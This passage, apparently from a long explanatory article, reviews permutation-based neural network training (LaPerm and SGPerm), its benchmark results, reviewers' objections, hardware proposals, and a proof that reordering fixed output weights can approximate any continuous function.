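LaPerm can work only if ordinary updates leave useful information in the ranking of the weights. To see whether they do, Qiu and Suda defined the ranking distance, which is the number of places that a weight has moved in the ranking of its weight vector since the previous step:

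D[i] = |Rₜ[i] − Rₜ₋₁[i]|

In the worked example, the ranking went from (3, 0, 2, 1) to (2, 0, 3, 1). The distances are (1, 0, 1, 0), with a mean of 0.5, or 0.125 after dividing by the vector's length.

Qiu and Suda tracked the mean and standard deviation of this distance in the first layer of their small MNIST network, where each neuron has 784 weights, during ordinary training without synchronisation. With SGD, the mean fluctuated with no clear trend, especially while the learning rate was at its initial 0.1, which they attributed to the random choice of batches. With Adam, the mean changed more smoothly, which they attributed to Adam's averaging over past gradients. A reviewer suggested checking this explanation with SGD plus momentum, a simpler method that also uses past gradients.

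Adding L2 regularisation to Adam made changes of rank more frequent and larger. The penalty pulls the weights closer together, so an update of a given size moves a weight past more of its neighbours. The ranking distance can therefore rise without the network learning more, which is a weakness of the measure. The distance also counts weights that have not moved. If three weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the last falls to 0.05, the ranking changes from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 0), and all three have a distance above zero.

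With plain Adam, the mean distance rose sharply around the 24th and 29th passes through the data, and the loss on the test images then got worse. Qiu and Suda suggested that the network had begun to overfit most of the training examples, so fitting the few unusual ones took a burst of reordering, which made the overfitting worse. If so, the ranking distance could indicate overfitting without any test data, but two jumps in one small network are weak evidence for that.

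They also observed that the loss curve was flatter when few weights were changing rank. Cai and colleagues found a less consistent relationship when they used LaPerm to fit a sine curve with a network of 1,280 permuted weights. At first, the loss fell steeply while only weights of middling value changed places. Then the loss levelled off, and more of the weights changed places. When the loss began to fall again, they did so less often. Cai and colleagues interpret the plateau as a period in which reordering prepares the network for the next improvement. This is plausible, but it means that a burst of reordering can accompany either rapid progress or none.

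### Choosing swaps from the gradients

The other method in *Permute to Train*, stochastic gradient permutation (SGPerm), uses the gradients after each batch to choose which weights to swap within a weight vector. It never introduces a new weight value, even temporarily.

For every position x, SGPerm keeps a running average of recent gradients, rₓ. If rₓ is positive, a smaller weight at x should reduce the loss, and if it is negative, a larger one should. Position x may take over the weight now at position y only if the change goes in the favourable direction, which Qiu and Suda write as

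rₓ · (wₓ − w_y) ≥ 0

Suppose the initial weights are again (0.3, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2), and r is positive at the first position and negative at the third. The first position can then take any of the other three weights, since all are smaller than 0.3. The third can take only 0.3, the only weight larger than 0.1. Swapping 0.3 and 0.1 satisfies both conditions and gives (0.1, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2), the same result as LaPerm's.

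Longer exchanges must form a cycle. The first position might take its weight from the second, the second from the third and the third from the first. SGPerm represents every permitted move as an arrow between positions in a graph, then searches the graph for cycles. The changes around a cycle add up to zero, so some weights must rise while others fall. SGPerm therefore cannot make an exchange when the gradients indicate that every weight should increase.

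A graph with N positions can contain more than 2ᴺ cycles, so Qiu and Suda reduce it before searching. One setting, the aggressiveness, prevents large jumps by restricting the size of each change to a band whose width is a fraction of the vector's range. The fraction shrinks from batch to batch until it reaches a set minimum. At each batch, SGPerm also divides the positions at random into small groups and allows moves only within a group. Weights in a random group are further apart in value than neighbours in the full ranking, so the method wastes less effort exchanging nearly equal numbers. Drawing new groups each time keeps weights from being confined to groups of similar values.

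The search begins at the position with the strongest gradient signal and follows arrows to the closest permitted weight, backing up when it reaches a dead end. Once it finds a cycle, it sets those positions aside and starts again from the strongest remaining one. The loss may not fall even if every move in a cycle is favourable on its own, because gradients describe the effect of small changes and these moves are large.

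SGPerm chooses its permutations explicitly, but its search time can grow with the cube of the group size. It also has separate settings for the initial aggressiveness, the initial group size, how fast each changes and where each stops. LaPerm adds only the sync period to the settings of its inner optimiser, and Qiu and Suda recommend it because it needs less computation and is easier to tune.

### What the inner optimiser contributes

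One reviewer listed as a weakness that LaPerm "still relies on an inner standard SGD optimizer" to find the order. This may matter for some claims, but not for the claim that a good arrangement of the random weights exists, because anyone can check that the finished network contains only its initial values and test how well it performs. The approximation theorem of Cai and colleagues doesn't depend on any particular algorithm either.

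LaPerm also shows that a practical procedure can find such an arrangement, but between synchronisations the procedure gives the weights values that no rearrangement of the initial weights could produce. The gradients that determine the next order come from these intermediate networks. A good result therefore does not show that one could find the same order by rearranging the weights alone.

LaPerm is even weaker evidence that ordinary training amounts to rearranging the random start. Adam on its own never has its weights replaced with rearranged initial values, so after the first synchronisation it would follow a different path from the Adam inside LaPerm. LaPerm's success does show that k ordinary updates, starting from an arrangement of the initial values, leave enough information in the ranks of the weights to be worth keeping. This was not true of a whole training run for Conv4, which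 was nearly useless after its single synchronisation.

Cai and colleagues suggest replacing the inner optimiser with faster search methods, including the algorithms that align the neurons of two trained networks, which take seconds to minutes on a large ResNet. But those algorithms need a second network to match, which permutation training doesn't have. Qiu and Suda end their paper by asking for an optimiser that finds the order without the extra work of adjusting the weights' values. SGPerm comes closer to this than LaPerm because its weights always keep their initial values, but it still needs gradients to choose which weights to exchange.

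## How well permutation-trained networks perform

LaPerm's main accuracy results date from 2020 and come from two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A network trained by permutation made slightly fewer mistakes on MNIST than the same network trained with Adam, but usually made slightly more on CIFAR-10.

Qiu and Suda trained five convolutional networks with LaPerm, using Adam as the inner optimiser. For comparison, they also trained the networks with Adam alone and, in most cases, with Lookahead. They measured accuracy immediately after a synchronisation, when a LaPerm network's weights are its initial weights in a new order.

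| Network | Images | Weights | Passes through the data | Batches between synchronisations (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv7 | MNIST | 325,000 | 45 | 20 |
| Conv2 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3 million | 125 | 1,000 |
| Conv4 | CIFAR-10 | 2.4 million | 90 or 125 | 1 to 2,000 |
| Conv13 | CIFAR-10 | 14.9 million | 125 | 1,000 |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 760,000 | 200 | 250, 400 or 800 |

The number in a "Conv" name is the number of convolutional layers. The ResNet50 here is a narrow version for small images, with about a third as many weights as Conv4.

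### Handwritten digits

Conv7 learned from 60,000 images of digits, slightly rotated, shifted and zoomed at random. With a synchronisation every 20 batches, LaPerm restored the initial values 2,700 times during training, each time keeping only the order of the weights from Adam's updates. This did not visibly reduce accuracy, and the best result was an error of about 0.24% on the 10,000 test images, or 24 mistakes, slightly fewer than with Adam or Lookahead.

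LaPerm's lead over Adam may be luck, since a count of 24 mistakes has a sampling error of about five. Qiu and Suda also tracked accuracy on the test images throughout, with no separate set for choosing settings, which tends to inflate the best result of any method. The more important result is that LaPerm kept up with Adam. Nearly everything useful that Adam did to this network over 20 batches must have shown up in the ranking of the weights.

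The starting values made a small difference. The two He schemes gave similar accuracy, about 0.1 percentage points (ten test images) above the two Glorot schemes. One possible reason is that, in a layer with as many outputs as inputs, Glorot values are about 30% smaller than He values, and a permutation cannot enlarge them.

Qiu and Suda also started LaPerm from weights that had already been trained. They trained Conv7 with Adam from He normal weights, took the network at its best accuracy and shuffled the entries of each weight vector. Starting from these shuffled weights, LaPerm did about as well as with Glorot normal weights until the 25th pass, then stopped improving and ended with lower accuracy than it reached from the unadjusted He values. If training improves a network partly by finding better values, the shuffled weights might be expected to do better than fresh random ones.

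Qiu and Suda suggest that Adam had adapted the values too closely to their original order, which LaPerm could not recover after the shuffle. This seems plausible, because Adam can give each neuron values that suit the pattern it detects, and after a shuffle the neuron may start learning a different pattern that those values do not fit. The result suggests that the adjusted values were useful mainly in their original places.

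### CIFAR-10 against Adam and Lookahead

For the main comparison on photographs, Qiu and Suda started Conv2, Conv4 and Conv13 from He uniform weights and synchronised once per pass through the 50,000 training images. Under LaPerm, all three improved slowly at first and then steeply. LaPerm did better relative to the ordinary optimisers as the networks grew, which Qiu and Suda attribute partly to the number of possible orderings of the weights, about 10 to the power 8 million for Conv4 and 10 to the power 50 million for Conv13.

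Qiu and Suda present this comparison as curves and give few exact figures. In the abstract they describe LaPerm's performance as "similar to or better than that of regular optimizers", but in the discussion they acknowledge that Adam usually did slightly better. A reviewer objected to the submitted version's claim that LaPerm beat Adam on Conv13, because the two curves looked the same. The clearest numbers are for networks that started with half their weights at zero. LaPerm reached about 78% with Conv2 and 88.5% with Conv4. Ramanujan and colleagues had reached about 78% and 86% with the same architectures by masking half of the random weights.

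Another reviewer asked whether LaPerm and the ordinary optimisers had been tuned equally and how often each run had been repeated, and still had doubts after the reply. These questions matter most for ResNet50, where Qiu and Suda tried three values of k and reported the best. A difference of a percentage point in either direction on CIFAR-10 therefore means little. It is safer to conclude that reordering random weights brought these networks close to Adam's results.

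### How often to restore the initial values

The sync period k sets how far Adam can move the weights before LaPerm restores the initial values. Qiu and Suda trained Conv4 for 90 passes with ten values of k, from 1 to 2,000. With batches of 50 images, LaPerm synchronises 90,000 times over the run at k = 1 and 45 times at k = 2,000.

Runs with k of 100 or less improved quickly but finished with much lower accuracy. The run with k = 2,000 improved most slowly at first but reached the highest final accuracy. Until about the 60th pass, a larger k went with lower accuracy, and after that the relationship reversed. The final ordering was the same on the training and test images. This suggests that frequent synchronisation did not simply prevent overfitting, which should have lowered accuracy on the training images while raising it on the test images.

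The learning rate may partly explain why small-k runs stalled. It began at 0.001 and fell by 40% every ten passes, so after 60 passes Adam was moving each weight by at most about 0.00005 per batch. In a Conv4 filter with 576 He uniform weights, neighbours in the ranking are on average 0.00035 apart. At k = 1, most weights could no longer reach their neighbours before synchronisation returned them to their old values, and at k = 20 they could pass only two or three, so the filters may have nearly stopped changing order. At k = 2,000, a weight moving steadily in one direction could still cross almost half the filter's range. Reordering could continue for longer in Conv4's largest fully connected layer, where each neuron has 8,192 inputs and the gaps are some 50 times smaller. Qiu and Suda suggest adjusting k to the learning rate in future work.

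At k = 2,000, accuracy rose sharply between synchronisations and dropped each time synchronisation restored the initial values. Qiu and Suda conclude that 2,000 updates may store information in the weights "beyond just permutations". They argue that this extra information is not fundamentally important, because the run discarded it 45 times and still reached the highest final accuracy in the sweep.

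That argument is only partly convincing. The sweep shows that a network can do without the extra information at the end of training. But the temporary values made the network more accurate while they were in place, and the gradients that determined the next order were computed on networks that contained them. Some of the drop may also come from Conv4's batch-normalisation layers, whose running averages still reflect the network before synchronisation.

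Increasing k must also stop helping at some point, because Conv4 reached only 13.8% accuracy with a single synchronisation after all 90,000 batches. Accuracy must either peak at some k between 2,000 and 90,000 or drop very suddenly. Without interruption, Adam arrives at an order that suits its own trained values, so LaPerm needs repeated synchronisations to find an order that works with the initial values.

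One reviewer considered LaPerm too sensitive to k. Qiu and Suda replied that accuracy responded predictably to k, and that raising k from 500 to 2,000 changed accuracy by only about 2%. Cai and colleagues later found that k made almost no difference when they fitted curves with LaPerm. However, they counted k in passes, and their smallest setting of one pass equalled 200 batches, so they never tried the frequent synchronisation that had done badly on CIFAR-10.

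### Starting with many weights at zero

When some of the starting weights are randomly set to zero, LaPerm can also change which inputs a neuron is connected to. Suppose a neuron starts with the weights (0.3, 0, 0, −0.2), and Adam moves them to (0.1, 0.25, −0.01, −0.3). Synchronisation puts the largest initial value, 0.3, in the second position and a zero in the first, so the vector becomes (0, 0.3, 0, −0.2). The neuron has lost its connection to the first input and gained one to the second, so it still has two connections.

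Qiu and Suda set half of Conv4's weights to zero at random and repeated part of the sweep. The zeros did not noticeably hurt accuracy, especially when k was large, and accuracy improved at k = 1,000. They then trained an equally sparse Conv4 with Adam, which could change the remaining weights but not the positions of the zeros. This network did about as well as LaPerm with k = 50, and worse than LaPerm with k of 200 or more.

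This is some of the better evidence that location matters, because LaPerm could choose the connections but not tune their strengths, while the other method could only tune the strengths, and choosing the connections helped more. However, the network's connections had originally been chosen blindly, so moving them had an obvious benefit. Training a sparse network with LaPerm also takes as much computation as training a full one, because between synchronisations Adam updates every position, including the zeros.

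ResNet50 is a harder test because it has fewer weights to spare. Qiu and Suda set 0%, 30%, 50% or 70% of its initial weights to zero, and each time LaPerm performed comparably to or better than Adam on the full network. At 70%, only about 230,000 weights were non-zero.

Training was very unstable. With 30% zeros, the network seemed to have failed: for almost 20 passes, its training accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. When the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its value at the 80th pass, training accuracy rose to 95% within three passes. Qiu and Suda infer that LaPerm had been building a good order all along, though the accuracy didn't show it. Alternatively, the early steps may have been so large that each synchronisation wrecked the network, and it may have learned most of what it needed once the steps became smaller. Comparing the order of the weights just before the cut with their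 final order could help distinguish these explanations.

In all five networks, accuracy stayed close to that of the full network with up to 70% zeros and fell severely at 90% or more. Qiu and Suda placed the zeros uniformly at random, except that they never removed more than 20% of the first layer, where the weight vectors are short. At high rates, this crude method can leave a layer with too few connections to pass a signal on, so the collapse at 90% may be due more to where the zeros were placed than to permutation.

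### One value for every connection

LaPerm also works, though less well, when all the nonzero weights are equal. Qiu and Suda built two small networks for MNIST. One had no hidden layer, with 40% of its weights at zero and the rest at 0.08. The other had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, with 90% of its weights at zero and the rest at 0.03. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so LaPerm could only change which connections were nonzero, with the number fixed for each neuron. In the network without a hidden layer, each digit's output is the sum of a chosen set of pixels, multiplied by 0.08.

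Over 30 random starts each, the simpler network reached about 85.5% accuracy and the deeper one about 53%. Guessing gives 10%. A search that built weight agnostic networks neuron by neuron, with a choice of activation functions, had reached about 92% with fewer connections.

The deeper network's poor result came largely from how Qiu and Suda had distributed the zeros across its layers. Removing 90% of the weights in every layer left each of the ten output neurons with about six connections to the 64 neurons below it. When they removed 93% of the weights in the first layer, 86% in the second and only 67% in the last, each output neuron had about 21 connections, and test accuracy rose to 78.14%.

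In these networks the weight values contain no information about the digits, so the classification must come from the pattern of connections. However, LaPerm found the patterns using Adam, which gave the weights different values between synchronisations. The accuracies are far below Conv7's 99.76%, but Conv7 is a larger, convolutional network, so the gap does not measure how much a range of weight values improves accuracy.

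### Dividing a weight vector into order, common values and a remainder

Qiu and Suda explain their results by separating what training changes into two parts, the locations of the weights and their values. They then divide the values into a distribution common to many neurons and each neuron's deviations from it. Their formula for a trained weight vector puts the common values θ in neuron j's order σⱼ and adds the deviations as a remainder δⱼ:

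wⱼ = σⱼ(θ) + δⱼ

They hypothesize that a suitable θ in the right order is enough for a good network, and that δⱼ adds the last bit of accuracy. They also expect changes in order and changes in value to become easier to separate as training goes on.

The formula does not by itself say how much of a weight vector belongs to each part. Take the vector (0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and the common values −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. We can write it as

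(0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) + (0.3, −0.1, 0, −0.1)

or as

(0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3) + (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0.1)

and there are 22 other ways, each with its own order and its own remainder. The obvious way to make the decomposition unique is to choose the order that makes the remainder smallest, which is the first one here, because it follows the ranking of the original vector. That settles the order, apart from ties, but the size of the remainder still depends on the choice of θ.

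A reviewer complained that the formula "just assigns variables to quantities that are still defined in a vague way". An earlier draft had said that changes in location and in value become "increasingly perpendicular", without defining the term. NeurIPS accepted the paper because all the reviewers found it interesting and novel, but urged Qiu and Suda to make it clearer.

Even if the decomposition were unique, a small remainder could still matter, because a network can be very sensitive to small changes in some directions. The Conv4 run with a single synchronisation comes close to testing this directly. It kept the order of Adam's weights but not their values, which nearly destroyed the network. The values therefore mattered a great deal in that network, unless the outdated normalisation averages caused the damage. LaPerm's good results show that training can produce a network that does not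 need the remainder, but not that the remainder in an ordinary network is dispensable.

Qiu and Suda also speculate that adjusting values too early makes a network appear to learn quickly but hinders the search for a good order. The shuffled MNIST weights fit this idea. Qiu and Suda also cite the small-k runs, which started quickly but finished low. This argument is hard to follow, because a small k gives Adam less time to adjust the values before they are reset, so those runs should have suffered least from premature adjustment.

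### Batch normalisation

Conv2, Conv4, Conv13 and ResNet50 all contain numbers that LaPerm does not permute. A batch-normalisation layer takes a signal x, subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a trained scale γ and shift β:

output = γ · (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues had shown earlier in 2020 that training only γ and β, with all other weights left at their random initial values, gives usable networks. A reviewer of Qiu and Suda's paper therefore asked how LaPerm handles γ and β. If training them accounted for most of a network's performance, the order of the weights might matter much less than it seemed to.

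Qiu and Suda responded with a new experiment on ResNet50, the network with the most normalisation layers. At every synchronisation they reset all the scales to 1 and all the shifts to 0, so the network they measured had no trained scales or shifts. Over three repetitions, final accuracy fell by about one percentage point, which largely answers the objection for ResNet50. They do not report using batch normalisation in Conv7, which produced the MNIST result, so the objection does not seem to apply there.

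The reset leaves the rest of the layer in place, however, and dividing by the standard deviation helps a network with fixed weight values. If all of a neuron's incoming weights double, so do x − mean and the standard deviation, and the output stays the same. Batch normalisation therefore removes the effect of each weight vector's size, which permutation cannot change. Qiu and Suda kept these layers because the networks may be hard to train without them. It is not known how well LaPerm would do on CIFAR-10 without any normalisation.

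### Larger networks and other tasks

Reviewers also objected that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small and easy, and asked about ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. One doubted that the results would carry over from classification, where only the largest output counts, to regression, where the output must be the right number. Another asked whether LaPerm would work with inner optimisers other than Adam. Qiu and Suda restricted their claims to classification and left larger experiments and other optimisers for future work.

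Cai and colleagues answered the question about regression, at least for functions of one to three variables. They wrote that there was "no evidence to report a significant advantage" for permutation training on more diverse tasks with ordinary graphics processors. No replication on a large image network or a language model seems to have appeared by late 2026, although one could easily have gone unnoticed.

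Without larger tests, the accuracy results show only that LaPerm can find a good arrangement of the random weights in a handful of modest networks. CIFAR-10 networks with millions of weights have far more capacity than the task requires, so they can more easily do without the freedom to choose weight values. A network that needs all its capacity might lose more accuracy without that freedom. The ResNet50 runs with 70% zeros are the best evidence against this worry, but they also used very small photographs in only ten categories.

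### Fixed-weight hardware

On an ordinary processor, changing a number is no harder than moving it, so permutation training has no obvious practical advantage. In a physical neural network, where each weight is a component such as a resistor, the components are simpler if their values never have to change. Qiu and Suda proposed building such networks from fixed components with random values and using a switching circuit to decide which input goes to which component. Resetting the switches would give the network a new task. Cai and colleagues suggested something similar for photonic chips, which compute with light and store each weight in a cell of adjustable material.

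Permutation could also make a network smaller to store or send. The recipient needs only the rule that generated the random weights and the final order of each weight vector. Storing the order of n items takes about log₂(n!) bits, which is roughly 8 bits per weight for a vector of 576 weights and 11 for one of 4,608, compared with the usual 32 for an unrounded weight. Rounding weights to 8 bits saves about as much without any special training. As one reviewer noted, the recipient still has to rebuild the full network before running it, so permutation doesn't reduce the memory needed to run it.

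It is unclear whether anyone has built permutation-trained hardware. Cai and colleagues say that two processors described in 2021 by Atsutake Kosuge and others at the University of Tokyo applied the idea, but other accounts from Kosuge's group describe a different method. According to a 2021 project report published by JST, a Japanese research funding agency, Kosuge's networks learn a separate activation function for each neuron, so they need fewer neurons and connections. On CIFAR-10, the resulting processor was over 2,000 times more power-efficient than earlier accelerators of the same type and accuracy.

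Li, Zhan and colleagues (2024) describe in more detail a later processor from the group, designed to classify CIFAR-100 images with little energy. Every weight is either +1 or −1, and training removes 80% of the connections. The chip needs no memory for weights, because each weight is a wire to either the positive or the negative input of an adding circuit. Pan, Li and colleagues list the same three steps in *A Coarse- and Fine-Grained LUT Segmentation Method Enabling Single FPGA Implementation*: reduce the weights to +1 and −1, remove unnecessary connections, and learn the activation functions. Neither paper describes reordering a set of initial weights.

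Much of what these processors have learned is in the wiring, as in Qiu and Suda's networks of equal weights. But training also chooses the signs and activation functions, so the processors' 68.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is not evidence about permutation training. A chip presented in 2022, which Li and colleagues use as a benchmark, is closer to the idea of leaving random weights alone. It uses random numbers as its weights, so it does not have to store them and spends less energy reading memory.

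## What a rearrangement of fixed weights can represent

LaPerm came close to Adam on small photographs, but it is unclear whether the remaining gap came from its search or the fixed values. If even the best order of the weights gives a poor network, a better search won't help. Counting the orders gives a first idea of what they can represent. For one simple kind of network, Cai and colleagues also proved that the right order is enough.

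### Counting the orders

The order of n different weights can store log₂(n!) bits of information. Stirling's formula gives a good approximation:

log₂(n!) ≈ n · (log₂ n − 1.44)

For n = 1,000 this is about 8,500 bits, or 8.5 bits per weight, whereas a mask stores at most one bit per weight.

These numbers limit how much a neuron can memorise. Suppose it has to sort P random inputs into two classes assigned by coin flips. Each order of the weights gets all P right with probability 2^(−P), so the chance that at least one of the n! orders succeeds is at most n!/2^P. A neuron with 1,000 weights therefore has almost no chance of fitting many more than 8,500 random labels by reordering, or many more than 1,000 by masking.

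A neuron whose weights can take any value can fit only about two random labels per weight, or 2,000 in this case, so the number of orders doesn't prevent a rearranged neuron from matching an ordinary one. But 8,500 is only an upper limit, because many orders produce nearly the same output. For example, swapping two weights that differ by 0.0002 hardly changes it.

The values of the weights also determine which functions the orders can produce, and so whether any order is useful. If all 1,000 weights are positive, they still have 1,000! orders, but no order makes the neuron's output fall when one of its inputs rises.

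### How many labels one neuron can fit

Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution*, calculated how much memory capacity a neuron loses when its weights must follow a given distribution. They were interested in the brain, where connection strengths have a characteristic distribution. For a neuron with very many weights, fixing the distribution effectively fixes the set of weight values, leaving only their order to choose.

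The neuron in their calculation has no bias. It receives inputs drawn from a normal distribution and has to give each the right one of two random labels. The number of labels it can fit per weight is

2 · c², where c = ∫₀¹ Q⁻¹(u) · P⁻¹(u) du

Here Q⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the neuron's weights lie, after the weights are scaled to have a mean square of 1. P⁻¹(u) is the corresponding value for a standard normal distribution. The integral is the average of the product Q⁻¹(u)P⁻¹(u) over u.

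The normal distribution appears because a freely trained neuron has normally distributed weights when it has fitted as many labels as it can. If we replace those weights with fixed values in the same rank order, as LaPerm's synchronisation does, c is the cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one. The formula gives these capacities:

| Fixed values | Share of capacity kept (c²) | Random labels per weight |
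|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | 100% | 2 |
| Uniform, mean zero | 95% (3/π) | 1.91 |
| Normal, with half the weights set to zero | 86% | 1.71 |
| All equal | 0% | 0 |

A neuron therefore loses nothing when its weights come from a long list of normal values, and about 5% when they come from a uniform list. The loss is modest even when half the weights are zero, as in some of Qiu and Suda's networks. The scale of the values does not matter here, because doubling all the weights does not change any classification.

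Zhong and colleagues derived the formula using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics and a simplifying assumption. Their simulations agreed with it except for distributions very close to two-valued. If half the weights are +1 and half are −1, the formula gives 1.27 labels per weight. The counting argument shows that the true figure cannot exceed 1, because n such weights have fewer than 2ⁿ distinct orders.

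Random labels test only memorization. When there is a rule to learn, fixed weight values can even help. Zhong and colleagues also trained one neuron (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), whose weights followed a skewed distribution. A student restricted to the teacher's distribution predicted new outputs better than an unrestricted student, because it already had suitable values and had to learn only their order. A student given only the sign of each teacher weight initially did worse, since training soon set half its weights to zero.

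A good order can be hard to find even when capacity is high. Zhong and colleagues searched for one by alternating gradient steps with steps that moved the weights towards the prescribed values, assigned in the weights' current rank order. They moved the weights only part of the way each time, because they found that moving them all the way in one step "strongly interferes with" the learning and often leaves some examples misclassified. LaPerm always moves the weights all the way, which may be another reason it did badly when it synchronised too often.

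### The approximation theorem

Capacity describes how well a single neuron can fit random labels, but a useful network has to reproduce a particular function. Classical universal approximation theorems, dating from 1989 onward, state that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like if it has enough neurons and its weights can be chosen freely. In a 2025 paper in *Neural Networks*, Cai and colleagues proved a version in which most of the network is fixed and only the order of the output weights can change.

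Their network takes one number x between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = α + γ · Σₖ [pₖ · ReLU(x − bₖ) + qₖ · ReLU(bₖ − x)]

where k runs from 1 to n. ReLU(x − bₖ) is a ramp that is zero up to the breakpoint bₖ and then rises to the right. ReLU(bₖ − x) is its mirror image, rising to the left. Each breakpoint has one ramp of each kind, so the hidden layer has 2n neurons, with incoming weights of +1 or −1. The output weights p₁, q₁, …, pₙ, qₙ form a single weight vector of length 2n, and they are what the permutation rearranges. The scale γ and the shift α apply to the whole output.

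The theorem states that for every continuous function f* on the interval from 0 to 1, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a width n and an order of the output weights for which |f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ε at every x. It has three versions:

| Breakpoints | Values of the output weights | Scale and shift | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | b₁, −b₁, …, bₙ, −bₙ | Chosen freely | Always |
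| Evenly spaced from 0 to 1 | b₁, −b₁, …, bₙ, −bₙ | Fixed at γ = 1, α = 0 | Always |
| Random, uniform between 0 and 1 | r₁, −r₁, …, rₙ, −rₙ, with each r random and uniform between 0 and 1 | Chosen freely | With probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ > 0, if n is large enough |

Only the version with a fixed scale and shift is about permutation alone, and it uses evenly spaced numbers instead of random ones. The random version needs two free numbers and requires every random value to be paired with its negative. Ordinary initialisation does not produce exact pairs, although a long list of draws from a symmetric distribution contains many near-pairs.

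### Building a function from steps

The proof first replaces the target function with a polynomial close to it, which ensures that the staircase built next has a finite number of steps. To build the staircase, the proof divides the vertical axis into bands of height Δh and places a step of the same height, up or down, wherever the polynomial crosses the middle of a band. The staircase then stays within Δh of the polynomial.

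If the weights can be chosen freely, two ramps can approximate a step well. One ramp starts a steep climb, and a second with the opposite weight stops it shortly after. These weights depend on the step's height, so steps of equal height would all need the same two numbers. Permutation can use each number only once, so Cai and colleagues needed a construction that works with different numbers for every step.

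They take four breakpoints b₁ < b₂ < b₃ < b₄, with the same distance d between the first two as between the last two. The eight values ±b₁, ±b₂, ±b₃ and ±b₄ go to the eight ramps as follows:

| Breakpoint | Weight of the right-hand ramp (p) | Weight of the left-hand ramp (q) |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | −b₁ | +b₄ |
| b₂ | +b₂ | −b₃ |
| b₃ | +b₃ | −b₂ |
| b₄ | −b₄ | +b₁ |

Both columns of weights add up to zero, because b₁ + b₄ = b₂ + b₃. To the right of b₄, all four right-hand ramps are rising, but their slopes cancel and the sum is flat. The same happens with the left-hand ramps to the left of b₁. In between, the sum climbs from one level to the other, and the difference between the levels is

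h = 4d · (b₄ − b₂)

Flipping all eight signs gives a step down.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a step of height 0.8 at x = 0.4 and the breakpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Here d = 0.2, so h = 4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. At x = 0, only the left-hand ramps are active, and their sum is

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.2

At x = 1, only the right-hand ramps are active:

−0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2

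The eight ramps thus climb from −0.2 to 0.2. Multiplying by γ = 2 and adding 0.4 turns this into a climb from 0 to 0.8:

| x | Sum of the eight ramps | After scaling and shifting | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

The result matches the target exactly outside the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, but inside it the result rises gradually instead of jumping. Closer breakpoints make the climb steeper but also lower. If the four breakpoints are spaced d apart, the height is only 8d². At d = 0.01, the height is 0.0008, so γ must be 1,000 to raise it to 0.8.

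### Making the unused weights cancel

A permutation cannot switch off the remaining neurons as a mask could, so hundreds of leftover weights could easily overwhelm the few that build the steps.

The cancellation uses the fact that the two ramps at a breakpoint add up to a straight line if their weights are opposite:

b · ReLU(x − b) − b · ReLU(b − x) = b · x − b²

Swapping the two weights in a pair reverses the sign of its line. The leftover pairs therefore add up to one straight line, whose slope is the sum of the leftover values, each with a freely chosen plus or minus sign. The shift α can cancel the line's constant part, so the signs only need to make the slope small.

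Cai and colleagues do this by sorting the values from largest to smallest, pairing neighbours and taking the difference within each pair. They then sort these differences and alternately add and subtract them. The total is between zero and the largest gap between neighbouring values.

We can use this to complete the example. Suppose the network has 11 breakpoints, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The step uses four of them, and the pair at 0 has weights of zero, so six pairs are left over. Their values in order are 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, with differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Adding and subtracting the sorted differences gives 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1, or written out in full:

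0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

The leftover line has a slope of 0.1, which γ doubles to 0.2. With a suitable shift, the line changes the output by at most 0.1 in either direction. The network now approximates the step using all 22 of its output weights.

Adding breakpoints narrows the gaps between them, which reduces the leftover slope. But if each step used neighbouring breakpoints, its height would shrink even faster, and the large γ needed to restore the height would also magnify the leftover line. The proof avoids this by leaving many unused breakpoints between the four that each step uses. For example, with 100,001 breakpoints, neighbouring ones are 0.00001 apart. A step can use every thousandth breakpoint and keep its height of 0.0008. The leftover slope is then at most about 0.00002, or 0.02 after multiplication by 1,000.

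The unused breakpoints in between also remove the need for γ. Moving all four breakpoints of a step one place to the right gives a second step of the same height at almost the same position, built from different values. In the example, 1,000 such copies fit, and their heights add up to 0.8. To replace the shift α, the proof uses another arrangement of eight values on four breakpoints, which produces a constant instead of a step. With breakpoints at 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the constant is exactly 0.2. Reversing the signs gives −0.2, so the remaining weights can cancel in groups.

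This construction needs a very wide network. For one full wave of a sine curve and an error of at most 0.4, the proofs require at least 50,000 breakpoints if the scale and shift are free, and at least 1.6 million if they are fixed. This particular argument needs those widths, but much narrower networks may do as well if their weights are arranged better.

### From even spacing to random values

The proof for random values works by finding an evenly spaced network inside a much wider random one. The probability that none of n random breakpoints falls within a distance r of a given point is (1 − 2r)ⁿ. With 5,000 breakpoints and r = 0.001, this is about 0.00005, so the chance of missing at least one of 100 required points is below 0.5%. The same reasoning applies to the random output weights.

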